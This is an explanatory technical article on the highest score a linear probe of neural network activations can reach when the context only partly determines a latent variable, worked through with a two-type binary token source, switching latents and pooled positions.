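# How high a linear probe can score when the context does not determine the latent variable

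## What does it mean for a context to leave a latent variable undetermined?

Linear probing is a method for studying what information a neural network contains. A researcher runs text through a trained network, records the numbers it computes internally, and fits a linear model to predict a property from them, such as a word's part of speech or the position of a chess piece. If the predictions are accurate on new text, the property can be read from the network's internal state. Alain and Bengio introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), and probes are now a standard tool for analysing neural networks.

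Sometimes the text does not determine the property. A few chess moves give some indication of how strong a player is, but they don't determine the player's exact rating, so a probe for the rating will make mistakes no matter how good the network is. The size of this unavoidable error depends on the text and on the process that produced it. A researcher who ignores it may blame the network for lacking information that was never in its input.

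### The network, its activations and the probe

Most of these networks are next-token predictors. A token is a unit of text such as a word, a word fragment or a single character. The predictor takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its last step is to compute a score for each candidate and apply the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The context, C, is everything the model has received up to a given position.

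The activations, H, are the vector of internal values that the network computes from the context at a given layer and position. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, researchers usually take this vector from the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared channel to which each layer adds two contributions. One comes from an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and the other from a small feed-forward network, which transforms the vector in place. The vector may have thousands of entries in a large model and as few as 16 in the small models used in theoretical work. After training, the same context always yields the same activations. So any information H carries about this particular text came from the context, which the network interprets using general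 knowledge stored in its weights during training.

A latent variable, Z, is a quantity that shaped the data but is not written in it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) models all text as words generated with certain probabilities from hidden concepts, such as a topic like sports or politics, with only the words visible to a reader or a network.

A linear probe connects H to Z. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) writes it as a map from a layer's output to a property z, fitted on a dataset of inputs whose z the researcher already knows. In the linear case the probe computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, of the entries of the activation vector h. The weights w and the constant b are all that it learns; the network itself stays frozen. For a numerical latent the weighted sum is the prediction, and the method is ordinary linear regression. For a latent with two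 values, 0 and 1, logistic regression turns the sum into a probability,

P(Z=1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

and for more than two values the softmax does the same job. Researchers keep the probe this simple on purpose, because a powerful probe could work out the answer by itself, and its success would then show little about how the network had arranged the information.

Two scores are in common use. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the probe's most probable value is the true one. For numerical latents the usual score is R²:

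R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of Z from its mean).

A probe that always guesses the average value gets an R² of 0, and a perfect one gets 1. R² measures how much of the latent's variance the probe explains, which can be very different from how much of the activations' variance the latent accounts for. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports a latent that a probe could read almost perfectly although it accounted for no more than about a tenth of the variance of the activations. R² is meaningful only on held-out data, meaning examples not used to fit the probe, because a probe with enough weights can memorise its training set.

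Even a good held-out score shows only that the information can be read from the activations. As Barez and colleagues stress, finding out whether the network uses that information requires altering the activations and observing the output.

### A source with two types

A small example shows exactly what an undetermined latent is. A source has a hidden type Z, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It emits a string of tokens, each 0 or 1. Each token is 1 with probability 0.7 if Z=1 and 0.3 if Z=0. Given the type, the tokens are independent. A network receives the string but not the type.

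Before any token arrives, all that anyone can say about the type is the prior, here P(Z=1) = 0.5. Bayes' rule gives the probability once the context is in:

P(Z=1|C) = P(C|Z=1) P(Z=1) / P(C).

The posterior, P(Z|C), is the distribution over the values of the latent variable Z given the context C. Its mean, E[Z|C], is called the posterior mean. If Z takes only the values 0 and 1, the posterior mean equals P(Z=1|C).

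Dividing Bayes' rule for Z=1 by Bayes' rule for Z=0 simplifies the arithmetic because P(C) cancels. The odds after seeing the context then equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, P(C|Z=1) / P(C|Z=0). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of Z=1 and Z=0.

For the two-type source the prior odds are 1, so the log-odds start at 0. Every 1 in the string multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 and so adds ln(7/3), about 0.847, to the log-odds. Every 0 subtracts the same amount. After n tokens, k of them ones, there have been k steps up and n−k steps down:

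log-odds = (k − (n−k)) · ln(7/3) = (2k − n) · ln(7/3).

The function 1/(1 + e^−L) converts the log-odds L back to a probability. Logistic regression uses the same function, so a logistic probe's weighted sum is an estimate of log-odds. With three tokens there are four possible counts.

| Ones among three tokens (k) | 2k − n | Log-odds | P(Z=1 given the context) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −2.542 | 0.073 |
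| 1 | −1 | −0.847 | 0.3 |
| 2 | +1 | +0.847 | 0.7 |
| 3 | +3 | +2.542 | 0.927 |

None of the four posteriors is 0 or 1. For example, a type-1 source emits the string 110 with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, and a type-0 source emits it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. The ratio is 7 to 3, so seven in ten of the sources that emit 110 are type 1. Because these sources produced identical text, a network must compute the same activations for all of them, and a probe on those activations must give the same answer for all of them, which will be wrong for some. The order of the tokens doesn't affect the posterior, and a 1 and a 0 cancel, so 110 gives the same posterior as a single 1.

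Psychologists have used this set-up for decades. Edwards (1965), in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, had people judge which of two mixtures of red and blue poker chips filled a bag, and compared their estimates with Bayes' theorem. Cut the Knot's *Bayesian Odds* reproduces a puzzle of his in which one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, another holds the reverse, and a coin flip decides between them. Twelve draws with replacement give eight red and four blue, a difference of four. The log-odds are therefore 4 × 0.847, or about 3.39, and the mostly red bag has a probability of 0.967. Most people guess lower, and Edwards found that his subjects' estimates were reliably less extreme than the theorem's, even in this very simple task. That shortfall is the observer's error, whereas an observer who assigns 0.7 after the string 110 is making no error, because the string supports nothing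 more certain.

### Fixed, not yet resolved, and unresolvable

Unlike the type of the source, some latents are fully determined by the context. In the board game Othello, players place discs and flip each other's, and a transcript lists only the placements. The position of the board is latent because it appears nowhere in the transcript, but anyone who replays the moves by the rules arrives at the same board. The posterior therefore puts probability 1 on that board, and Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, takes the best attainable score for an Othello probe to be exactly 1. Replaying the flips takes computation, and a network might well fail at it, but a latent that is hard to compute is still determined. If a probe for the board makes errors, they come from the network or the probe, not from missing information in the transcript.

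After three tokens, the type of the source is only partially identified, meaning that the context narrows its value down without fixing it. If Z=1, each token adds 0.4 × 0.847, or about 0.34, to the log-odds on average, so after a hundred tokens they are typically near 34 and the remaining doubt is negligible. In practice, the text often ends long before that. Player skill in chess is also a partially identified latent. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) probed one network for the squares of the board, which the moves fix, and for whether a player belonged to a weak or a strong group, which the moves only suggest. The best probes reached 99.6% for the board and 90.5% for skill. Nobody knows how well skill can be judged from those games, so the two scores cannot establish that the network tracks the board better than it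 tracks skill, although it may.

Other latents stay unresolved however long the context is, because two of their values give every text the same probability. Suppose the source had a third type, 2, which also emits a 1 with probability 0.7. A long string would separate type 0 from the other two, but it would not separate type 1 from type 2. Every string has the same probability under both, so the odds between them would stay where the prior put them, and a bigger network could not change that.

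Real text probably contains such latents. Liu and colleagues point out that the mapping from concepts to words is often many-to-one, and that a speaker's intent or tone can influence how a sentence is built without being observable in it. But if sarcastic speakers choose their words even slightly differently on average from sincere ones, each sentence holds a little evidence, and enough sentences would reveal which kind of speaker produced them, just as enough tokens reveal the type of the source. Text holds no evidence of intent only if both kinds of speaker produce every text with equal probability. I suspect that in most of the examples that come to mind, the evidence is weak rather than absent.

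Liu and colleagues also measure how far a text is from determining its latents by taking one minus the posterior probability of the most probable value. This measure is 0 for the Othello board. For the two-type source, it is 0.3 after the string 110 and 0.073 after 111, and it tends towards 0 as the string grows. For a source with the extra type 2 and equal priors, it tends towards one half whenever the true type is 1 or 2.

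Whether a latent is determined depends on both the context and the process that produced it, so its status can change from one token to the next. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, used a process similar to the two-type source in which this happens often. A hidden cause is + or − with equal probability, and two effects each agree with it with probability p, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the alphabet in use. The network receives three symbols in random order, one for each effect and one for the cause. Each effect moves the log-odds of the cause up or down by λ = ln(p/(1−p)), which is 0.847 at p = 0.7 and 2.197 at p = 0.9. After two effects, the log-odds are 2λ or −2λ if the effects agree, and back at 0 if they conflict. Once the symbol for the cause appears, the cause is determined and the log-odds are plus or minus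 infinity.

Mohammadpour and Franke note that the precise causal role of the hidden cause in the same experiment cannot be recovered, because of known limits on inferring causes from data. For example, the first effect could instead influence the "cause", which would in turn influence the second effect, with the same probability p of agreement at each link. Every triple of symbols would have exactly the same probability as before, and the random order removes any clue from position. A network trained on such text could predict it perfectly, but nothing in the text would show which process produced it.

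### Reading a score of 78%

Barez and colleagues give the usual reading of probe scores. High accuracy indicates that the information is present in the activations, while low accuracy suggests that it is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to recover it. They sensibly warn against concluding from a low score that the network does not encode the property. But information can be absent from the activations either because the network failed to extract it from the context or because the context never contained it.

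A probe's score depends both on how much the context reveals about the latent variable and on how well the network represents it. Garg argues that a raw probe score "has no fixed meaning". He trained networks to combine the results of several noisy studies and probed them for a hidden variable, the amount by which the true effects differ between studies. When he made the studies noisier, the probe's R² for that variable fell from 0.64 to 0.34. By his calculation, most of the drop occurred because the noisier data revealed much less about the variable, not because the network failed on unfamiliar data.

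*Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) compares the answers of trained models, rather than probes, with those of an exact calculation that uses the task's true parameters. On one task the model was right 83.0% of the time and the calculation 84.0%, so the model had almost no room to improve. On another, the model was right 78.3% of the time and the calculation 84.6%. Some of the second gap may be due to flaws in the model, but some may arise because the model has to estimate the parameters from examples in its context, while the calculation is given them.

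An accuracy of 83% or 78% doesn't mean much unless we know the highest accuracy possible. If a probe on a network's activations classifies the type of the source correctly 78% of the time, the model may be deficient, or the context may not contain the answer.

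## How high can a probe score, and how does the limit move with the length of the context?

For the source with two types, the highest possible accuracy after three tokens is 78.4%, so a probe that classifies the type correctly 78% of the time can barely improve. After eleven tokens the limit is 92.2%, and a probe that still scores 78% is far below it. Both limits follow from a short argument that applies to every network and every probe.

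### Why no probe can beat the context

A network computes its activations from the context, so H = Φ(C) for some function Φ. A probe g then computes its prediction from H. The prediction is g(Φ(C)), which is itself a function of C. Probing is therefore one way among many of predicting Z from the context, and it can't do better than the best of them. For any loss ℓ and any probe g,

E[ℓ(Z, g(H))] ≥ min over f of E[ℓ(Z, f(C))],

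where f ranges over all functions of the context, and the averages run over everything that the data-generating process can produce.

Garg gives this proof for R² and notes that it holds for both trained and untrained networks. The limit does not depend on the number of layers, the form of the probe, or the general knowledge in the weights, which is the same for every context. Some networks add random noise to their activations, but this does not help a probe if the noise is unrelated to Z.

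The ceiling is the best average score that any probe can reach given the full context, where the average is over all possible cases in their true proportions rather than over one particular test set. An optimal observer, which uses the true data-generating process to compute the exact posterior from the context, always reaches the ceiling.

A linear probe may fall short of the limit even when the activations contain all the information. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) gives a small example. A number O is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. An outcome has probability 0.731 if O is −1 or 1, and 0.5 if O is 0. Logistic regression on O can only predict a probability that steadily rises, steadily falls or stays the same as O grows. Because the outcome is equally likely at −1 and 1, the best it can do is ignore O and predict 0.654 every time. With O² as a second input,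 the regression reaches the limit, even though O² adds no information beyond O.

### The limit for each score

For accuracy, consider a single context c. A guess z is right with probability P(Z=z|C=c), so the best guess is the most probable value. Averaging over contexts gives

accuracy ≤ E[max over z of P(z|C)].

One minus this limit is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach from the given information. Sason and Verdú (2017) remark in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing* that researchers can rarely compute it directly. The two-type source is an exception because it has few distinct cases.

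For R², suppose that a probe predicts the number a in context c. Its expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(Z − a)² | c] = Var(Z|c) + (E[Z|c] − a)².

Only the last term depends on the prediction, and it vanishes when a is the posterior mean. Averaging what remains over contexts and dividing by the variance of Z gives

R² ≤ 1 − E[Var(Z|C)] / Var(Z) = Var(E[Z|C]) / Var(Z).

The two expressions are equal because Var(Z) = E[Var(Z|C)] + Var(E[Z|C]), by the law of total variance. The right-hand form is perhaps easier to picture. If the posterior mean barely changes from one context to the next, it can't track the latent variable, so the ceiling is close to 0.

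Log loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the probe gave to the value that turned out to be true. In any one context, its expected value is the entropy of the posterior plus a penalty, which is zero only if the probe's probabilities match the posterior. The limit is therefore

log loss ≥ H(Z|C),

where H(Z|C) is the standard notation for conditional entropy, the average entropy of the posterior, and has nothing to do with the activations H. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Lower is better for log loss, so this limit is a minimum.

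AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to latents with two values. It is the probability that a randomly drawn case with Z=1 gets a higher score than a randomly drawn case with Z=0, counting a tie as half. For any two contexts c and c′, ranking c above c′ contributes P(c|Z=1) · P(c′|Z=0) to the AUROC, and the opposite order contributes P(c′|Z=1) · P(c|Z=0). The first contribution is larger exactly when c has a higher likelihood ratio P(c|Z=1) / P(c|Z=0) than c′, and therefore a higher posterior probability of Z=1. Sorting contexts by their posterior maximizes the contribution of every pair, so the ceiling is the AUROC of the posterior used as the score. The log-odds give the same AUROC because it depends only on the order of the scores.

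### Three tokens from the two-type source

The four possible counts of ones are enough to work out every limit at n = 3.

| Ones (k) | Probability of k | P(Z=1 given the context) | Chance that the best guess is right | Variance of Z | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.185 | 0.073 | 0.927 | 0.068 | 0.261 |
| 1 | 0.315 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
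| 3 | 0.185 | 0.927 | 0.927 | 0.068 | 0.261 |
| Average | | | 0.784 | 0.157 | 0.482 |

The accuracy ceiling is 0.784 and the lowest possible log loss is 0.482 nats, compared with 0.693 for a probe that always answers 0.5. The variance of Z is 0.25 before any token arrives and averages 0.157 after the context is read, so the R² ceiling is 1 − 0.157/0.25, or 0.371. The AUROC ceiling is 0.837. This is the probability that a string from a type-1 source has more ones than a string from a type-0 source (0.744), plus half the probability that they tie (0.185).

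If one entry of the activation vector is exactly the posterior mean, linear regression will read it with a weight of 1 and still score an R² of only 0.371. Among strings with two ones, the prediction is always 0.7, so the squared error averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, the full variance in the table. To reduce this error, the entry would have to differ between identical strings. A researcher who saw only the score might well report that the network encodes the type only weakly. With the posterior mean as the probe's target instead of the type, the same entry would give an R² of 1.

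Reaching the ceiling on one score doesn't guarantee a perfect representation, either. A network that stores only whether ones or zeros are in the majority loses the difference between 110 and 111. A probe on that single bit still reaches the accuracy ceiling of 0.784, because the best guess depends only on the majority. The other three scores are more demanding, so the best R² falls to 0.323, the AUROC falls to 0.784 and the log loss rises to 0.522 nats.

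The ceilings for accuracy and R² constrain each other. Sason and Verdú quote an inequality of Cover and Hart between the Bayes error and the average variance of the posterior. For a latent with two equally likely values and an accuracy ceiling of a, it implies that the R² ceiling lies between (2a − 1)² and 2a − 1. For example, if the accuracy ceiling is 90%, the R² ceiling is between 0.64 and 0.8.

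### Latents with many values

For a latent with many values, such as the topic of a document, the exact Bayes error is often out of reach, and Fano's inequality gives a bound instead. If the latent has M possible values and the Bayes error is ε, then

H(Z|C) ≤ h(ε) + ε ln(M − 1), where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε).

The right-hand side bounds the information someone still needs to learn the true value after making the best guess. Learning whether the guess was right takes at most h(ε) nats. If it was wrong, which happens a fraction ε of the time, identifying the true value among the other M − 1 takes at most ln(M − 1) more. So if the remaining uncertainty is large, the error must be large too.

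If a document has one of 100 equally probable topics (4.605 nats of uncertainty) and its text supplies 2 nats of information about the topic, 2.605 nats remain. By Fano's inequality, the error rate ε is then at least 0.419, so no probe can identify the topic more than 58.1% of the time. Sason and Verdú show that equality holds when, in every context, one topic has probability 1 − ε and the others share the rest equally. Real posteriors seldom have this form, because a text about football, for example, makes other sports more probable than banking. The highest achievable accuracy is then below the limit given by Fano's inequality.

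Sason and Verdú also list upper bounds on the Bayes error, which is at most half the conditional entropy in bits and at most 1 − e^(−H(Z|C)) with the entropy in nats. For the 100 topics, the half-entropy bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't help, and the exponential bound is 0.926. The Bayes error could therefore be anywhere from 0.419 to 0.926. The range is narrower for the two-type source after three tokens, where Fano's inequality and the half-entropy bound put the Bayes error between 0.187 and 0.347. The true value is 0.216.

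Fano's inequality requires the true H(Z|C), but a trained probe's population log loss is at least that large and usually larger. Using the log loss in place of the entropy will therefore overstate the unavoidable error and may make a bad probe's errors look unavoidable. Upper bounds on the unavoidable error remain valid under this substitution, because a larger entropy only makes them looser.

### A longer context raises the limit

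As the string grows, all four limits for the two-type source improve.

| Tokens seen (n) | Accuracy | R² | Log loss (nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.160 | 0.611 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.371 | 0.482 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.515 | 0.384 | 0.901 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.760 | 0.201 | 0.974 |

How good an accuracy of 78% is depends on the length of the context. After one token it is impossible, and after three it is practically at the ceiling. It is about six percentage points below the ceiling after five tokens and 14 below after eleven. If a probe scored 78% at both the third and the eleventh token, a plot of raw accuracy would be flat, even though the network or the probe had failed to use much of the evidence in the eight additional tokens.

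The accuracy and R² ceilings don't always rise together. A second token leaves the accuracy ceiling at 0.70. If it agrees with the first, the best guess stays the same, and if it contradicts the first, any guess has a 50% chance of being right. But the R² ceiling rises from 0.160 to 0.276, because two tokens that agree justify more confidence than one. The same holds for every even n, where the accuracy ceiling equals its value at n − 1.

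This also explains why 0.837 appears twice in the table. The AUROC at n = 3 compares a three-token string from a type-1 source with one from a type-0 source. Each of the six tokens favours the correct order with probability 0.7, so the chance of ranking the pair correctly equals the accuracy after six tokens, which is the same as the accuracy after five.

The Bayes error falls exponentially with the length of the context, at a rate of about 0.087 nats per token. The optimal observer misclassifies a type-1 source when it emits more zeros than ones, and the most common strings of this kind have almost equal numbers of each. A balanced string of length n has probability (√(0.7 × 0.3))^n, and there are nearly 2^n such strings, so their total probability shrinks roughly like (2√0.21)^n = 0.917^n, which gives the rate −ln 0.917 ≈ 0.087.

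The general version of this rate is the Chernoff information between the two token distributions,

−ln min over s of Σ P(x|Z=1)^s P(x|Z=0)^(1−s),

where the sum runs over the possible tokens x, and s lies between 0 and 1. By symmetry the minimum for the two-type source is at s = 1/2. Park and Lee (2026), in *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems*, review the classical result for a fixed latent and tokens that are independent given its value. The Bayes error falls exponentially, and the rate doesn't depend on the prior. With more than two values, the pair that is hardest to tell apart determines the rate. Suppose that the source had an extra type that emits a 1 with probability 0.6. Its Chernoff information with type 1 is only about 0.0055, so the error would eventually fall about a sixteenth as fast as it does with types 0 and 1 alone. According to Sason and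 Verdú, Kanaya and Han showed that the conditional entropy shrinks at the same exponential rate as the error, so the best log loss approaches 0 at the same rate as the best accuracy approaches 1.

The exponential rate alone gives a poor estimate of the error in short texts. *Chernoff information of exponential families* (2011) notes that Chernoff information gives upper bounds on the Bayes error. For equal priors, the bound is ½ × 0.917^n. At eleven tokens this is 0.19, more than twice the true error of 0.078. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) cites a refinement by Efron and Truax, in which the error behaves like the exponential multiplied by a constant and divided by √n. With binary tokens the constant alternates between odd and even n, but the error still falls faster than the exponential alone predicts. From 11 to 21 tokens it drops from 0.078 to 0.026, about 34% of its former value,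 compared with the predicted 42%.

The ceiling rises more slowly when the evidence is noisier. If the two types emitted a 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, the rate would be 0.020, and the same accuracy would require roughly four times as much text. Copies of earlier tokens don't raise the ceiling. A source that printed every token twice would have the same ceiling after six tokens as the original has after three, and real text is full of near-repetitions.

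The limit can also fall even when the input length stays the same. For his task of combining noisy studies, Garg computed the exact posterior mean by numerical integration over the hidden variable. This gave an R² ceiling of 0.76 for the original studies and 0.40 for the noisier ones, so his probe's score of 0.34 on the noisier data was not far below the limit. He explains the fall with Fisher information, which measures how sharply data distinguish nearby values of a parameter. If the average effect were known, the information from each study would be inversely proportional to the square of its total variance, so doubling that variance would reduce the information to a quarter.

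### When the latent can switch

So far the source has kept its type for the whole string. Now suppose it flips to the other type with probability 0.05 before each new token, and the probe's target is the current type. Old tokens become less relevant, because the type may have changed since the source emitted them.

Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, worked out the optimal update for this situation in order to study human decisions. Let L be the log-odds after the previous token and r the probability of a flip. Before looking at the next token, the optimal observer replaces L by

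ψ(L) = L + ln((1−r)/r + e^−L) − ln((1−r)/r + e^L),

and then adds the evidence of the new token as usual. In terms of probabilities, if type 1 had probability p after the last token, it has probability 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) just before the next one. For example, two ones in a row gave a posterior of 0.845 when the type was fixed. With switching, the 0.7 after the first token shrinks to 0.68 before the second, and the posterior ends at 0.832.

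This adjustment limits the log-odds. Even if the observer were certain of the type after the previous token, the chance of a flip would leave a probability of 0.95, or log-odds of ln 19 = 2.944. A new token adds at most 0.847, so the log-odds can never exceed 3.792, a posterior of 0.978. Even an endless run of ones only brings the posterior to 0.962, where the loss from possible flips cancels the gain from each new token. The accuracy ceiling is an average over all contexts, most of which are mixed, so it stays below 0.962 however long the text is.

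When the log-odds are near zero, each update multiplies them by about 1 − 2r, here 0.9. Evidence from a token ten positions back then keeps about 35% of its weight, so adding more text at the beginning soon makes almost no difference. *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments* (Veliz-Cuba, Kilpatrick and Josić, 2015) analyses a continuous-time version with Gaussian evidence. If the observer has to answer at a fixed time, accuracy levels off below 1, at a level that depends only on how much information arrives during an average stay in one state. If the observer may wait for strong evidence before answering, accuracy can get as close to 1 as desired. Scoring a probe only at positions where the posterior is extreme is a similar selection and raises the ceiling, although with this binary source it still can't pass 0.962.

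Errors also cluster just after a switch. After a long run of ones, the optimal observer puts about 0.96 on type 1. If the source then flips, a single 0 is far too little evidence to reverse that judgement, so the observer is wrong for several tokens. *Performance of normative and approximate evidence accumulation on the dynamic clicks task* (2019) examines this in a laboratory task where the subject judges which of two streams of clicks currently has the higher rate. When switches are rarer, the best possible accuracy recovers more slowly after each one but levels off higher. So if a probe lags behind the true state after a switch, the network may still be tracking that state as well as possible. A probe that reacted faster would give more false alarms at other times.

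### Values that produce the same text

The error falls exponentially only if every value of the latent produces different text, which Park and Lee assume. The source with the extra type 2, a duplicate of type 1, breaks this assumption. With equal priors for the three types, the accuracy ceiling is 0.333 without any context and 0.467 after one token, because the tokens help to separate type 0 from the rest. As the context grows, the ceiling approaches 0.667, because the optimal observer eventually recognises type 0 whenever it occurs but can only guess between types 1 and 2. If the probe only has to distinguish type 1 from type 2, the ceiling is 0.5 at every length.

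The ceiling levels off for a switching latent because old evidence becomes irrelevant to its current value, and for duplicate types because a longer context eventually adds no more useful evidence. A level ceiling therefore doesn't show that the network has stopped making progress.

### Truncated windows and pooled positions

The ceiling depends on which part of the text could have reached the activations. If a network receives only the last three of eleven tokens, its ceiling for the type of the source is 0.784. Comparing its probe with 0.922, the ceiling for all eleven tokens, would attribute to the network a gap of about 14 points that is due to the missing tokens. Garg proves that removing information can never raise the ceiling, and uses the same inequality to define a floor, the best score reachable from a simpler part of the input.

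For a truncated text, the correct posterior is conditioned only on the tokens in the window. For the switching source, this means restarting the calculation from even odds at the first token of the window. The posterior computed from the full text is not an adequate approximation, because it still depends on the discarded tokens.

Truncation also happens inside a transformer. Before the first attention module, the activation vector depends only on the current token and its position, so a probe there can score at most 0.70 on the type of the source, even at the end of a long string. In some transformers, each attention module reads only a fixed number of positions back, but later modules can draw on more of the context because the vectors they read already contain information from further back. The maximum score can therefore differ between layers at the same token.

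Researchers often pool many positions into one data set to get more examples, so the ceiling depends on the mix of positions. With equal shares of strings of 1, 3, 5 and 11 tokens, the accuracy ceiling is the average of the four separate ceilings, 0.811, and the R² ceiling is 0.451. An accuracy of 0.81 would be almost as high as possible on this data set, but it could not be compared with the same score on a data set of longer strings. The pooled AUROC ceiling is not the average of the separate ceilings, because AUROC also compares cases from different positions. For equal shares of one-token and three-token strings, it is 0.776, while the average of the two separate ceilings is 0.768.

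Pooling can also hurt a linear probe in another way. If the activations contain the number of ones, k, the log-odds are (2k − n) · 0.847, so the constant that the probe must learn depends on n. A single probe for all positions can reach the ceiling only if the activations also encode n linearly. Reporting each position's score beside its own ceiling avoids both problems.

### Scores above the ceiling

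No probe can beat the ceiling over the whole population, but measured scores sometimes exceed it. The least worrying cause is sampling noise. On a test set of 500 three-token strings, a perfect probe has an expected accuracy of 78.4%, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so it would score 80% or higher on about one test set in five. If a researcher tries many layers and reports the best one on the same test set, the reported score can easily exceed the ceiling by a few points.

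Leaked labels are more serious. Suppose a researcher probes each string at several positions and then splits the examples at random, so that the fifteenth token of a long string is in the training set and the twentieth is in the test set. Both have the same label, so a probe with enough weights can learn to recognise the string and recall its type instead of inferring the type from the tokens. Splitting by string prevents this. A related mistake is to label the texts with another classifier. The target is then the classifier's output, which is a function of the text, so the ceiling may be 1 even if the text barely identifies the real latent.

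A probe can also score above the ceiling if its activations come from later positions than the ceiling assumes. If the ceiling is for three tokens but the activations come from position five, the probe can score 0.83, which is within the ceiling for five tokens. An indexing error of one or two positions is enough to cause this. Averaging the activations over a whole text has the same effect, and so does using a bidirectional network, because the activations at every position then depend on the entire text.

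Finally, the ceiling may be wrong because the calculation misdescribes the information available. The 0.784 ceiling assumes that both types are equally common. If 90% of the sources in the probe's data set were type 1, a probe that ignored the activations and always answered "type 1" would score 0.90, and the true ceiling after three tokens would be 0.91. Document length, formatting or the order of the data set can also carry information about the latent. If a score stays above the ceiling on a large, cleanly separated test set, the researcher has left something out of the calculation, or the process that produced the text is not the one assumed.

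## What must a good next-token predictor store about a latent it cannot determine?

A ceiling limits how much the activations can reveal about a latent variable, but it doesn't guarantee that they reveal anything. The training loss depends only on the probabilities that the network gives to the next token, so the only reason to expect the activations to contain information about the latent is that this information improves the predictions.

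### The best prediction is an average over the latent

The usual training loss is log loss, applied to the next token x. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, show that a network which outputs the distribution q instead of the true distribution p pays an average penalty of

Σ p(x|c) ln( p(x|c) / q(x|c) ),

the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. The optimal predictor therefore outputs the true distribution. By the law of total probability, that distribution is

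P(x|c) = Σ over z of P(x|z, c) · P(z|c).

Each value of the latent implies its own prediction, and the posterior supplies the weights. For the two-type source, let p be the posterior probability of type 1. Then

P(next token is 1 | c) = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

After three ones, p is 0.927 and the next token is 1 with probability 0.671. A model that treated its best guess, type 1, as certain would predict 0.7. This raises its average loss by only 0.002 nats, because p is already close to 1. After 110, p is 0.7 and the correct prediction is 0.58, so predicting 0.7 adds 0.032 nats. The average increase over all three-token strings is 0.021 nats per prediction. The increase could be far larger for other sources. If type 1 never emitted a particular token, a model that treated type 1 as certain would have infinite loss the first time that token appeared.

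Solving the formula for p gives p = (P(next token is 1 | c) − 0.3) / 0.4, so an output of 0.671 gives the posterior of 0.927. A network computes its output from its final activations, so if the output is optimal for this source, those activations must contain the posterior. But this works only with two types. If three types emitted a 1 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, certainty about the middle type would give the same prediction as an even split between the outer two.

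Müller and colleagues demonstrated this averaging with small transformers that they trained only on step functions, which jump from one level to another at a single point. The networks still predicted smooth curves, close to the exact posterior average. That average is smooth because many different steps fit the same few data points, and averaging steps at many positions gives a gradual slope.

The weights in the average come from the process that generated the training data, even when the network reads text from another source. In another example from Müller and colleagues, the observer assumes that a coin lands heads with probability 0.3 or 0.6, but the coin is fair. After a few tosses the average prediction is close to 0.5. With more tosses the posterior concentrates on 0.6, the value nearer to 0.5, and the predictions get worse. A network that is optimal for its training data can therefore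 have a confident but wrong posterior about unfamiliar text.

### When the order of the tokens does not matter

A predictor doesn't have to keep the whole context if a summary will do. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, start from the idea of a predictive sufficient statistic, which is a function s of the context that satisfies

P(next token | context) = P(next token | s(context)).

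Zhang and colleagues identify such a statistic for three kinds of data. The first is exchangeable data, in which reordering the tokens doesn't change a sequence's probability. Such data behave like independent draws from a distribution with an unknown parameter θ. For example, a source might emit a 1 with unknown probability θ, drawn from a Beta(2, 8) distribution with mean 0.2. After k ones among n tokens, the next token is 1 with probability (2 + k)/(10 + n). The pair (k, n) is therefore sufficient for predicting the next token, and it also determines the posterior over θ. They argue that this holds for exchangeable data in general, so an embedding (their term for the activation vector) that supports perfect prediction at every length must determine the posterior over θ.

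The definition covers only the next token, so it requires less than it may seem to. In the Beta example, the probability that the next token is 1 is 0.2 before any tokens have arrived, and it is 0.2 again after ten tokens with two ones. If the next token is a 1, the probability rises to 0.273 in the first case but only to 0.238 in the second, because the ten tokens have already narrowed down θ. The predictor needs only the value 0.2 for the next prediction, but it also needs n for the one after that.

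Predictions over a long future contain much more, and *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) describes how to recover the posterior from them. The method draws a token from the predictive distribution, appends it to the context, and repeats until the sequence is very long. The frequency of ones in that sequence approximates one draw from the posterior over θ, and the frequencies from many such sequences approximate the posterior. If an optimal predictor for the two-type source generated many long continuations of the string "110", the frequency of ones would approach 0.7 in about 70% of them and 0.3 in the rest. The posterior is therefore implicit in the predictor's behaviour, even if no single activation vector represents it.

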